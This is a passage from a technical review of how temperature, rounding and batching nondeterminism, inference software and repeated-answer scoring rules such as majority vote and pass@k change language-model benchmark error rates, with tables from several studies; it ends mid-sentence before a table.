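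The published results show signs of this problem. If the eleven groups had been independent and temperature had no effect, the Kruskal-Wallis statistic would average 10. For seven of the nine models it was below 4, so the groups were far more alike than separate samples of questions would be. The test also ignores the order of the temperatures, which makes it weak at detecting a steady trend. There may have been such a trend, because most models' accuracy declined gradually as the temperature rose, though not significantly. The study therefore shows that temperature had no large effect, but not that accuracy is equal at all temperatures.

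The same test can also give a significant result when the average score hasn't changed. For GPT-3.5, the result was significant on two of the ten question sets, analytical reasoning and SAT mathematics. Renze and Guven traced this to temperature zero, where the model tended to get a question right either in all ten attempts or in none. At higher temperatures, it more often got a question right in some attempts and wrong in others, but its average score stayed similar.

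*The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2025) made a more precise comparison and found differences of one to three points on several models between greedy decoding and the average of 32 sampled runs at T = 1. The models were tested on MMLU-Redux, a set of 3,000 MMLU questions with manually rechecked answers, and reasoned in writing before they answered.

| Model | Error rate, greedy | Error rate, T = 1 | Change in points |
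|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 17.4% | 17.6% | +0.2 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 16.8% | 17.8% | +1.0 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 34.5% | 35.7% | +1.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 50.3% | 51.6% | +1.3 |
| Yi-1.5-6B | 47.9% | 50.4% | +2.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 35.6% | 38.3% | +2.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 52.2% | 49.3% | −2.9 |

Sampling raised the error rate of six models and lowered that of Llama-3-8B. An average over 32 runs has a standard error of only about 0.1 points here, so chance in the sampled answers can't explain the larger differences on these questions. The 2.7-point increase for Qwen2-7B is doubtful, because another table in the same paper gives its greedy error rate as 39.0%, which would turn the increase into a small decrease. Song and colleagues nevertheless regard their MMLU results as consistent with those of Renze and Guven, and they are in the sense that Renze and Guven's test would probably have missed effects of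 this size.

Tasks without answer options were more sensitive to sampling. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with numerical answers, Qwen2-7B's accuracy was 83.5% with greedy decoding and 72.0% with sampling. Song and colleagues attribute the stable MMLU scores to the small number of possible answers.

Newer models were less sensitive in a test of factual recall. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, asked 1,094 questions on which reliable sources disagree, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on 26 or 27 August 1910. The models had to write their own answers, and only a reply with all the documented versions counted as complete. Four open models answered every question once at T = 0 and once at T = 1:

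| Model | Complete answers, T = 0 | Complete answers, T = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 20.9% | 20.7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 15.8% | 16.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 22.5% | 22.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 11.3% | 11.8% |

Pan and colleagues used McNemar's test, which compares the two conditions question by question, and found no significant difference for any model. This is a better test than the 2024 one, but it doesn't rule out a small effect either. If a tenth of the questions changed from complete to incomplete or back, the standard error of the difference would be about one point. The questions also differ from multiple-choice ones, so the result is only indirect evidence about tests such as MMLU-Pro.

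### Why replies fall apart above 1

When Renze and Guven raised the temperature of GPT-3.5 above 1, its accuracy fell quickly and reached zero at about 1.6. Random guessing would still have got a fifth or more of the questions right, so a score of zero means the replies no longer contained usable answers.

The softmax formula explains how this can happen so suddenly. Suppose that at each step one sensible token has a probability of 99.99% at T = 1, and 100,000 unsuitable tokens share the remaining 0.01% equally. The chance of drawing at least one unsuitable token in a 400-token reply is then about 4%. At T = 0.7, that chance falls to about 1 in 180,000. At T = 1.3, the unsuitable tokens have a combined probability of 1.2% at each step, and the chance of drawing at least one in the reply rises to 99%. A single odd word need not ruin a reply, but the model continues from text that includes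 it, which can make further odd words more likely.

*Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, 2026) measured how temperature changes the error rate of thirteen open models with 1.7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered 50 MMLU-Pro questions three times at temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3. The prompt asked for written reasoning, but the separate "thinking" mode that some models offer was off. Replies were limited to 1,024 tokens and counted as wrong if the scoring program could not extract an option from them.

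| Model | Error rate, T = 0.7 | Error rate, T = 1.0 | Error rate, T = 1.3 | Unparsed, T = 0.7 | Unparsed, T = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.0% | 62.0% | 90.0% | 19% | 81% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.0% | 66.7% | 96.7% | 15% | 85% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38.7% | 40.7% | 67.3% | 26% | 51% |
| Hermes-3-8B | 53.3% | 64.0% | 72.7% | 5% | 41% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 60.7% | 59.3% | 78.0% | 33% | 70% |
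| Llama-3-8B | 56.0% | 57.3% | 72.7% | 2% | 31% |
| Mistral-7B | 70.7% | 65.3% | 80.0% | 14% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.7% | 34.0% | 42.0% | 1% | 9% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 36.7% | 44.7% | 41.3% | 18% | 22% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 36.7% | 35.3% | 40.0% | 9% | 17% |
| Qwen3-8B | 39.3% | 40.0% | 42.0% | 17% | 17% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 52.0% | 52.7% | 52.7% | 11% | 15% |
| Qwen3-4B | 36.0% | 39.3% | 35.3% | 11% | 11% |

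When the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, the first six models lost 17 to 38 points of accuracy, and the other seven lost at most 10. In the first six, the share of replies that hit the token limit or had no readable answer rose by 26 to 78 points. The share of finished replies with a wrong option stayed the same or fell, so the extra errors came from missing answers. One reply from Llama-3.1-8B began with a sensible plan for an accounting problem but then broke down into strings such as "H sieve Con Palette sediment conduit France".

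For three of the six models, accuracy hardly fell among the replies that still reached an answer. At T = 1.3, only 19 of Llama-3.1-8B's 150 replies stated an answer in the requested form, but 15 of these were correct, the same rate as greedy decoding on the same questions. For Hermes-3-8B, however, 48% of the properly stated answers were correct, compared with 64% under greedy decoding. The higher temperature seems to have damaged that model's reasoning as well as its format.

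Age and size alone do not explain the difference between the two groups of models. Qwen3.5-9B, released in 2026, was fragile, while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B was not. Hermes-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B share a base model and differ only in later training, yet Hermes lost half as much as Llama. On GSM8K, where replies were about half as long, only two of the thirteen models lost more than 12 points.

The stable models also became much less accurate at higher temperatures. La Rosa tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B on MMLU-Pro at temperatures up to 2.0. At T = 1.5, the scores of Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B had fallen by about 40 points, and at T = 2.0 all three models answered no questions correctly.

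With only fifty questions, the intervals for these losses typically extend about ten points on each side. The questions all came from the business category, but Llama-3.1-8B lost even more, 43 points, on a second set drawn from all 14 categories. Llama-3.2-3B lost almost the same amount when La Rosa ran it with different software. Smaller differences in the table are less reliable. For example, Hermes-3-8B appears to lose 11 points between temperatures 0.7 and 1.0, but in a later rerun with the same questions and settings, its error rate was 57.3% at both.

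The results may not carry over to large models or to models in thinking mode. La Rosa tested thinking mode only briefly, on 25 MMLU-Pro questions, and Qwen3-8B's score fell 10 points between temperatures 0.7 and 1.3.

Some software removes improbable tokens before each draw, which can prevent the collapse. A common method, top-p sampling, keeps only the most probable tokens that together reach a set probability, such as 95%. Another, top-nσ, keeps tokens whose scores are close enough to the highest one. In La Rosa's tests, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy at T = 1.3, averaged over four compressed versions of the model, rose from 7% to 16% with top-p and to 49% with top-nσ. The latter is about the model's accuracy at T = 0.7. On the stable models, none of the methods brought a clear gain at 0.7 or 1.0. Two evaluators who both report "T = 1.3" can therefore get very different error rates if only one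 removes improbable tokens.

### What unparsed answers do to the error rate

If unparsed answers count as wrong, the error rate is *u* + (1 − *u*)(1 − *a*), where *u* is the share of unparsed answers and *a* is the accuracy among the rest. A model that gets 80% of its parsed answers right has an error rate of 21.6% if 2% of its answers are unparsed and 44% if 30% are.

Other rules give other results for the same replies. The original scoring program for MMLU-Pro picks a random option when it finds no answer, and with ten options this is right a tenth of the time. An evaluator could also leave unparsed answers out altogether. Applied to La Rosa's figures for Llama-3.1-8B, the three rules give approximately these error rates:

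| Treatment of unparsed answers | T = 0.7 | T = 1.3 | Increase in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as wrong | 52% | 90% | 38 |
| Pick one of ten options at random | 50% | 82% | 32 |
| Leave out | 41% | 47% | 6 |

The last rule makes the higher temperature look nearly harmless, even though the model failed to answer four out of five times. It also compares the temperatures on different questions, because the replies that can be parsed at T = 1.3 tend to be to easier ones. Counting unparsed answers as wrong is better for someone who needs an answer every time, but it is a poor measure of the model's knowledge. Reporting the unparsed share next to the error rate lets readers distinguish missing answers from wrong ones.

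The scoring program sometimes fails to extract an answer that the model clearly gave. La Rosa had Claude Fable 5.1 classify a sample of 152 replies without telling it the temperature or which model had written them. The scoring program had extracted no answer from 26 of these replies, but 15 of the 26 contained a clear answer in an unexpected form. For example, Qwen3-8B wrote the letter J in bold type where the program required parentheses. Of the other 11, six were incoherent, four were refusals and one had hit the token limit. The sample was chosen to include many doubtful cases, so these proportions are not typical.

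The token limit causes errors even at ordinary temperatures. At T = 0.7, OLMo-3-7B reached the limit in 47% of its MMLU-Pro replies. Its error rate was 60.7% overall, but only 31% among replies that stated an answer in the requested form. A higher limit would probably help in this case, but a sample of Llama-3.1-8B's replies that hit the limit suggests it wouldn't help much at T = 1.3. All eight sampled replies at T = 0.7 were coherent reasoning cut short, while all eight at T = 1.3 were nonsense.

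An extraction rule can also count an incoherent reply as a wrong answer. On GSM8K, the program falls back on the last number in the reply, and incoherent text usually contains one. The same collapse therefore appears as wrong answers on GSM8K and as unparsed answers on MMLU-Pro. An evaluator can detect it on either test by counting how many replies hit the token limit and how many state the answer in the requested form. Neither count requires an answer key, and in La Rosa's runs they separated the fragile models from the stable ones.

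### Models that no longer accept a temperature

Users of open models can set any temperature, and a default applies if they don't. La Rosa found defaults of 0.6 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.8 in llama.cpp, a popular program for running open models, while the documentation for OpenAI's and Anthropic's interfaces listed 1.0.

Several current commercial models do not let users change the default temperature. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a guide for developers, says to remove the temperature setting from every request unless reasoning is off. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol can't run without reasoning, so their temperature is fixed. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna still accept the setting when reasoning is off. The restriction is not new. In *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes an error message that allows only the default value of 1. OpenAI also withholds token probabilities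 when reasoning is on, which rules out scoring by the probability of the correct letter.

Anthropic's models differ in which temperatures they accept. Claude Fable 5.1 rejects any temperature other than the default, according to the documentation of LiteLLM, a program that forwards requests to many providers. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* explains that users also can't turn off the model's reasoning and that the model determines how much to reason. Claude Sonnet 4.6 apparently still accepts other temperatures, because Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) warn that text generated with a non-default value might lack the company's watermark.

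Claude Opus 4.7 no longer supports the temperature setting either, but OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, ignores the setting instead of returning an error. An evaluator who requests temperature zero through OpenRouter gets ordinary sampled replies without a warning and may report them as greedy decoding.

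## Why answers differ between runs at temperature zero

Even when a provider applies temperature zero, the same question can get different answers. Greedy decoding involves no random draw, so it would always pick the same tokens if the token scores were always identical. In practice the scores vary slightly, because computers round numbers and the rounding can depend on what else the server is doing.

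### From a rounding error to a different answer

Token scores come from very long sums. A computer stores each number with limited digits and rounds after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, whose exact total is 101.2. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 after each addition and ends with 100. If it adds the numbers in pairs instead, it gets 100 and 0.8, whose sum of 100.8 rounds to 101.

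Many models run in BF16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only two to three significant decimal digits, so the order in which numbers are added can change the result. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. In BF16, the result is about 1.008 if the computer adds the two small numbers first, and exactly 1 if it adds 0.0016 and 1 first.

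The order of the additions depends on how many requests the server processes together. Servers group requests from different users into batches because graphics processors (GPUs) work most efficiently when they do many similar calculations at once. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with a GPU that adds four numbers for each request. With a single request, part of the GPU would otherwise be idle, so the software splits the sum between two processing units and then combines the halves. With four requests, each unit has enough work and adds up whole sums from left to right. These are the two orders in the example above. The batch also keeps changing while a model writes, because other requests arrive and finish.

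*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) attributes the differences to changes in batch size, which users can neither see nor control. A common explanation is that the parallel units of a GPU finish in an unpredictable order, which changes the order of the additions. According to the paper, this does not happen when a model generates text. A GPU that repeats the same matrix multiplication on the same data gets exactly the same result every time.

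Rounding rarely matters when one token is far more probable than the rest, but it can change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. On a different hardware setting, "have" got 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so greedy decoding chose "have" instead. The two token scores were only about 0.125 apart in the first case. BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are also 0.125 apart, so if the scores were in that range, a single rounding step would explain the change.

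Once one token differs, the model continues from a different text. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B answer 350 requests one at a time and then again in changing batches. The two replies to a request were usually identical for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference they seldom matched for more than a few.

A flip is more likely in a longer reply. If each token had a 1 in 1,000 chance of flipping, about 10% of 100-token replies would contain at least one flip, compared with 99% of 5,000-token replies. Many flips are harmless, such as "that" instead of "the". But a flip can change the answer letter if it leads the model into a line of reasoning that ends at a different option. The success probability on such a question is then between 0 and 1 even at temperature zero, and the test has some answer noise.

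### A thousand identical requests

Thinking Machines Lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, at temperature zero. Each response was 1,000 tokens long. There were 80 different texts among them, and the most common appeared 78 times. All the responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed on Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are correct, so this difference would not have changed a test score.

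The company then switched the affected calculations to batch-invariant code, which adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. After that, all 1,000 replies were identical, which is strong evidence that changing batches had caused the differences.

The fix slows the server down because a fixed order prevents the software from choosing the fastest way to split the work. On a smaller model, 1,000 short replies took 26 seconds with the normal code, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds with an improved one. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* gives later figures for SGLang, a popular program for running open models. In one test, 50 trials produced up to 18 different replies in normal mode and only one in deterministic mode. Deterministic mode took 34% longer on average with the two faster versions of the code.

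A single request that needs a deterministic reply can slow down every request in its batch. Gond and colleagues found that SGLang generated 931 tokens per second for 11 ordinary requests, but only 415 when one of them required a deterministic reply. Their system generates text at normal speed, checks it with a fixed order of additions, and regenerates it from the first token that fails the check.

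Another approach keeps the fast code but fixes the batch size, filling empty slots with dummy entries. Zhao and colleagues use it for most of the generation process, and *BlockLock* (2026) reports particularly low overhead for a similar method.

| Source | Method | Normal time | Deterministic time | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | Batch-invariant code, first version | 26 s | 55 s | 112% |
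| Thinking Machines Lab | Batch-invariant code, improved | 26 s | 42 s | 62% |
| LMSYS | Batch-invariant code | varies | varies | 34% on average |
| Zhao and colleagues | Batch-invariant code | 19.4 ms per step | 88.4 ms per step | 356% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Fixed batch size | 19.4 ms per step | 32.6 ms per step | 68% |
| *BlockLock* | Fixed batch size | varies | varies | 5% to 7% |

The table's figures come from different models and workloads, so they can't be used to rank the methods. *BlockLock*'s figure, for example, comes from batches of only four requests. But the overhead is low enough that an evaluator with their own hardware can usually get deterministic replies.

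### Twelve hardware settings and three number formats

Yuan and colleagues measured how much these effects change a score. They ran four models with greedy decoding in 12 settings, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32 requests. They repeated this in three number formats: BF16, FP16 (also 16 bits, but more precise) and FP32 (32 bits and far more precise). The five tests contained mathematics and programming problems without answer options. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 settings, in percentage points, for two of the tests, AIME'24 (30 problems) and MATH500 (500 problems).

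| Model | AIME'24, BF16 | AIME'24, FP16 | AIME'24, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.2 | 5.7 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.6 | 6.0 | 0 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The first two models reason at length before they answer, and their AIME'24 scores varied much more than those of the other two. The 9.2-point standard deviation is the source of the paper's headline figure of "up to 9% variation", but on a test of 30 problems it amounts to fewer than three problems. It is also suspiciously high. If the result on each problem varied independently, the expected standard deviation would be at most √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points, which requires a 50% chance of solving every problem. Some of the variation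 may be luck, since there are only 12 scores, or some settings may have raised or lowered the chance of solving several problems at once.

MATH500 is more informative because it is longer. If answers to different problems flip independently, the answer noise is the squared standard deviation times the number of problems. In BF16 this gives 0.03 to 0.13 for the four models. Kassis's repeated runs with ordinary sampling gave about 0.04 on a different model and test. Greedy decoding in BF16 on changing hardware can therefore be roughly as noisy as sampling.

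Most differences in the text did not affect the score. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gave at least two different replies across the 12 settings to 99.6% of MATH500 problems in BF16, 86% in FP16 and about 6% in FP32. Yet the standard deviation of its BF16 score was only one point.

FP32 needs about twice as much memory and time as BF16. Yuan and colleagues also built a version that stores the model in 16 bits and calculates in 32, which was almost as stable as FP32 and used 34% less memory. They prefer several sampled runs with error bars if the evaluator has enough compute, and recommend FP32 for a single greedy run.

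### Ten runs on commercial services

Evaluators who use a model through a company's service usually can't choose the number format or the batch size. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) tested five models through such services, including GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B. They used four MMLU subjects and four tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems, with 100 to 282 multiple-choice questions each. They ran each model ten times per task at temperature zero with a fixed seed. On some tasks, accuracy differed by 5 to 15 percentage points between the best and worst runs.

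The paper's main measure is the total agreement rate, the share of questions on which all ten runs agree. One version compares the full text of the replies, and the other compares only the answer option extracted from each reply. For GPT-4o on professional accounting, all ten runs gave identical text on 4.6% of the questions and the same option on 66.7%. The measure doesn't use the answer key, so ten identical wrong answers count as agreement.

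The total agreement rate also depends on the number of runs, so rates from different numbers of runs are not comparable. If a model chooses its usual option 95% of the time, the probability that every run chooses it is 77% for five runs and 60% for ten.

The paper is also often cited for a gap of up to 70% between the best and worst possible performance, which is larger than the difference between any two runs. Atil and colleagues calculated the best possible score by counting a question as correct if at least one of the ten runs got it right, and the worst by counting it only if all ten did. On college mathematics, Mixtral-8x7B had a best possible score of 75% and a worst possible score of 3%, while its median run scored 31.5%.

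Such a gap can arise even when every run has the same expected score. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of getting each of 100 questions right. The chance of getting a question right at least once in ten runs is 1 − 0.7^10, or 97%, and the chance of getting it right all ten times is practically zero, so the gap would be 97 points. The ten runs' actual scores would have a standard deviation of 4.6 points, and the best run would typically beat the worst by about 14. Zhao and colleagues nevertheless cite the 70% as a gap between observed outcomes of repeated runs.

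Atil and colleagues could only guess at the causes, because they had no access to the companies' servers. When they ran Llama-3-8B on their own GPUs without the usual optimisations, the results were deterministic. This fits the batching explanation, but hosted services may also vary other things between requests, such as the hardware. The title of the published version, *Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments* (2025), explicitly limits its scope to hosted services.

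The models in that study are old, but newer ones have the same problem. Yang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SDS screen-positive prediction from structured questionnaires in university students*, used models to predict whether students would score above the threshold of a depression questionnaire. The model output a probability, and the software classified the student as positive if the probability was at least 0.5. Over five calls per student at temperature zero, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini gave inconsistent classifications for 62 of the 400 students (15.5%) and Google's Gemini 3 Flash preview for four (1.0%). At a temperature of 0.1, the rates were 16.5% and 0.8%.

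The inconsistent cases were mostly those with probabilities near the threshold. In a larger test with ten calls for each of 2,258 students at a temperature of 0.1, GPT-5.4-mini was inconsistent for all 47 students whose median probability was within 0.05 of the threshold, but for only 51 of the 1,497 whose median was at least 0.2 away. Its overall inconsistency rate was 23.6%, higher than with five calls, as expected when there are more chances for answers to differ.

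The contrast between the two companies' models is less clear than it looks because the GPT prompt contained two worked examples and the Gemini prompt contained four. The requests also went through OpenRouter, which ignores the temperature setting for at least one other model, so GPT-5.4-mini may not have used greedy decoding.

### The same model in different software

Changing the inference framework, the software that loads a model and generates its replies, can affect results more than repeating a run. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) compared six frameworks with greedy decoding, one request at a time and the same type of GPU, running each combination 12 times. On GPQA Diamond, the lowest and highest error rates among the frameworks differed by three to nine points.

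| Model | Lowest error rate | Highest error rate | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 61.1% (llama.cpp) | 65.2% (vLLM) | 4.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.2% (LMDeploy) | 77.8% (Ollama) | 3.5 |
| Qwen3 30B | 54.5% (transformers, Ollama) | 59.8% (vLLM) | 5.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64.1% (LMDeploy) | 72.7% (Ollama) | 8.6 |
| Qwen3 Thinking 30B | 27.3% (SGLang) | 30.7% (vLLM) | 3.4 |

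Most frameworks got exactly the same score in all 12 runs. The main exception was vLLM, whose accuracy with Qwen3 Thinking 30B varied by about ±2.6 points. Differences in batching can't explain this variation, because each batch held a single request. Pape and colleagues point to other optimisations that change the order of additions, such as reusing stored calculations for the beginning of a prompt.

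The largest gaps in the study arose because Ollama added an extra token to the start of some prompts and by default penalised the model for repeating words, which hurts written reasoning. On the mathematics test GSM8K, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's accuracy was 61.9% with Ollama and 78.5% with the reference framework. Turning off the penalty raised the Ollama score by 11.7 points. Such differences are systematic, so more runs would not average them out.

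Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026), in *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect*, found that sensitivity to the inference framework depends heavily on the model. They tested three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on six benchmarks, including MMLU. Under greedy decoding, switching from the reference framework to Ollama changed a Llama model's scores by an average of 5.5 points and a Gemma model's by 1.0. The study has one greedy run per combination, so its results can't show how much scores vary between repeated runs.

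One study attributes about 39% of the variance between frameworks at default settings to the frameworks themselves, and the rest to sampling and different defaults. Some of these defaults are unsuitable for tests. For example, the version of vLLM used in the study stops after 16 tokens by default, while Ollama sets no limit.

### What a fixed seed leaves unchanged

SGLang's deterministic mode gives the same reply to the same input and seed, even above temperature zero. As with any fixed seed, the repeated reply is one arbitrary outcome. Suppose a model's expected error rate on GPQA Diamond is 30% and its answer noise is 0.05, so a single run has a standard error of 1.6 points. If an evaluator fixes the seeds and measures 32%, ten repetitions will all give 32%, which is still two points too high. Averaging ten runs with different seeds would reduce the standard error to 0.5 points.

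With greedy decoding, a model's error rate can be identical in every run on one inference engine but different on another. Pape and colleagues found that Qwen3 4B had an error rate of 61.1% in all 12 runs with llama.cpp and 65.2% in all 12 with SGLang. Someone who saw only one of these series might conclude that the measurement had no uncertainty.

The same distinction matters for a claim by Yuan and colleagues that sampled evaluations in BF16 may need substantially more runs than in more precise formats. They averaged four sampled runs on MATH500 in each of six hardware settings. Across the settings, the averages had a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.6 points in BF16 and 0.03 to 0.33 in FP32. But with an answer noise of 0.05, the average of four fresh runs on 500 problems would have a standard error of 0.5 points, so the BF16 averages vary about as much as ordinary sampling would make them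 vary. The FP32 averages probably vary less because the same seeds reproduce many of the same replies, but this doesn't make them more accurate.

Zhao and colleagues guarantee identical replies only if the model weights, settings, hardware and software stay the same, so an update can change the score.

Using the same seed for two system messages does not remove chance from the comparison. A persona changes the token scores from the start of the reply, so the same random numbers soon select different words. After that, chance affects the two replies mostly independently.

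## How repeated answers are turned into one score

An evaluator who runs a test ten times has ten answers to every question but usually reports one error rate. Averaging the ten runs is the obvious method. Other scoring rules measure something different, so the same answers can give an error rate of 1% under one rule and 80% under another.

### Three questions, ten answers each

Suppose a model answers each question on a three-question test ten times, and its probabilities of answering them correctly on any one run are 0.95, 0.6 and 0.3. If the score for each question is the fraction of its answers that are correct, the expected error rate is 1 − (0.95 + 0.6 + 0.3)/3, or 38.3%.

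A strict evaluator might count a question as right only if all ten answers are right. The chance of this is 0.95^10, or 59.9%, for the first question, 0.6% for the second and nearly zero for the third, so the error rate across the three questions is 79.8%. A lenient evaluator might accept a single right answer, in which case even the third question is marked wrong only 0.7^10, or 2.8%, of the time. The last two rows of the table show a majority vote, which counts the most common answer and breaks ties at random.

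| Scoring rule | Error, p = 0.95 | Error, p = 0.6 | Error, p = 0.3 | Error rate of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the ten answers | 5.0% | 40.0% | 70.0% | 38.3% |
| All ten right | 40.1% | 99.4% | 100.0% | 79.8% |
| At least six right | 0.0% | 36.7% | 95.3% | 44.0% |
| At least one right | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| Majority vote, all wrong answers on one option | 0.0% | 26.7% | 90.1% | 38.9% |
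| Majority vote, wrong answers spread evenly over three options | 0.0% | 6.7% | 63.0% | 23.2% |

Only the mean has the same expected value for any number of answers. With three answers per question instead of ten, the error rate is 63.3% if all three must be right and 13.6% if one right answer is enough. Researchers therefore include the number of answers in the score's name. For example, "pass@10" requires at least one right answer in ten, and "pass^10" requires all ten to be right.

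An evaluator with ten answers to a question can also estimate these scores for fewer answers. *Sequent-Prover* (2026), a paper on training models for formal reasoning, gives the formulas. If *c* of *K* answers are right, the chance that *n* answers picked at random from them are all right is C(*c*, *n*)/C(*K*, *n*), where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The chance that all *n* are wrong is C(*K* − *c*, *n*)/C(*K*, *n*). With six right answers out of ten, the chance that three picked answers are all right is 20/120, or 16.7%, and the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 4/120, or 96.7%.

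Counting a question as correct if any run answers it correctly makes little sense on a multiple-choice test, because ten random guesses include the correct option 94% of the time with four options and 65% of the time with ten. The rule is more useful when guessing rarely succeeds and a checker, such as a program that verifies proofs, can pick out the right answer. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, had three open reasoning models answer 150 contest mathematics questions 16 times each. The majority vote was right in 78.4% of cases, and at least one answer was right in 87.7%. A perfect checker would therefore have scored 9.3 percentage points higher than the vote.

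### What a majority vote measures

A majority vote gives the error rate of a system that asks the model many times and returns the most common answer. Someone who asks once gets the mean error rate instead. The difference matters when developers publish voted scores. Google, for example, reported a result for Gemini Ultra on MMLU that used a vote among 32 answers, according to Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*

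As the number of answers grows, the vote becomes almost certain to pick the model's most probable option. Chen and colleagues call a question easy if the correct option is the most probable one, and hard if some wrong option is more probable. More answers therefore help on easy questions and hurt on hard ones. A question can be easy even when the correct option's probability is below 50%. If the correct option has 30% and three wrong options have 23.3% each, a vote among ten answers is right 37% of the time, and with enough answers it is almost always right. If the correct option still has 30% but one wrong option has 50% and the other two have 10% each, a vote among ten answers is right only 23% of the time, and this falls towards zero as more answers are added.

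When two options are almost equally likely, the vote needs many answers to settle. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) gives a rule of thumb of up to 4 divided by the squared difference between the two probabilities. A difference of ten percentage points would therefore need up to 400 answers.

On a test with both easy and hard questions, accuracy can rise and then fall as votes are added. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (Liu, 2026) works out the mathematics for questions with two possible answers. In one example, the model answers correctly with probability 0.8 on 60% of the questions and 0.3 on the rest, so a single answer is right 60% of the time. A vote among three answers is right 62.4% of the time, and a vote among five is right 63.0% of the time. With 101 answers, the vote is nearly always right on the first group and nearly always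 wrong on the second, so accuracy falls back to 60%. Chen and colleagues observed such a rise and fall with GPT-3.5 on MMLU physics questions.

Mean accuracy alone doesn't determine voted accuracy. If each run has a 0.75 chance of answering any two-option question correctly, voting raises accuracy from 75% towards 100% as runs are added. If the chance is 1 on 60% of the questions and 0.375 on the rest, accuracy also starts at 75%, but voting lowers it towards 60%.

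Small models show both effects on GPQA Diamond. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) collected at least 64 answers per question at a temperature of 0.7 and compared a 64-answer vote with a single answer.

| Model | Accuracy, single answer | Accuracy, vote of 64 | Questions on which voting hurt | Largest loss | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.2% | 36.9% | 56.6% | 47 points | 66 points |
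| Llama-3-8B | 27.3% | 31.3% | 65.7% | 46 points | 70 points |

Voting hurt on most questions but raised the average, because the gains on the rest were larger than the losses. The harm is also milder than it looks from the percentages, because a vote can only hurt on questions that the model would get wrong more than half the time anyway, and even a fall in the success probability from 5% to zero counts as harm.

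Voting helps most when wrong answers are scattered, as in the last row of the first table, but real models tend to repeat the same mistake. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models with written reasoning switched on and off, with eight answers per question. On GPQA Diamond, two wrong answers to the same question matched 61% to 65% of the time without reasoning and 74% to 77% with it, compared with 33% if wrong answers were spread evenly over three options. On 300 MMLU-Pro questions, they matched 59% to 60% of the time without reasoning and 75% to 77% with it, compared with 11% for an even spread over nine wrong options.

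Voting also helps reasoning models less, because they make fewer errors to begin with. On 500 mathematics problems in Althoubi's study, voting among eight answers raised accuracy by 1.1 percentage points for the reasoning models and 3.5 points for the others. In both groups, voting reduced errors by about a quarter compared with using a single answer.

### Right 51, 90 or 100 times out of 100

Some uses require a model that is right every time, and a mean error rate says little about this. An error rate of 20% could come from a model that always fails on the same fifth of the questions or from one that fails on every question a fifth of the time. Meincke and colleagues separated these cases by putting every GPQA Diamond question to GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini 100 times at temperature zero. They counted a question as right if at least 51, at least 90 or all 100 answers were right. With the standard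 prompt, the error rates were approximately:

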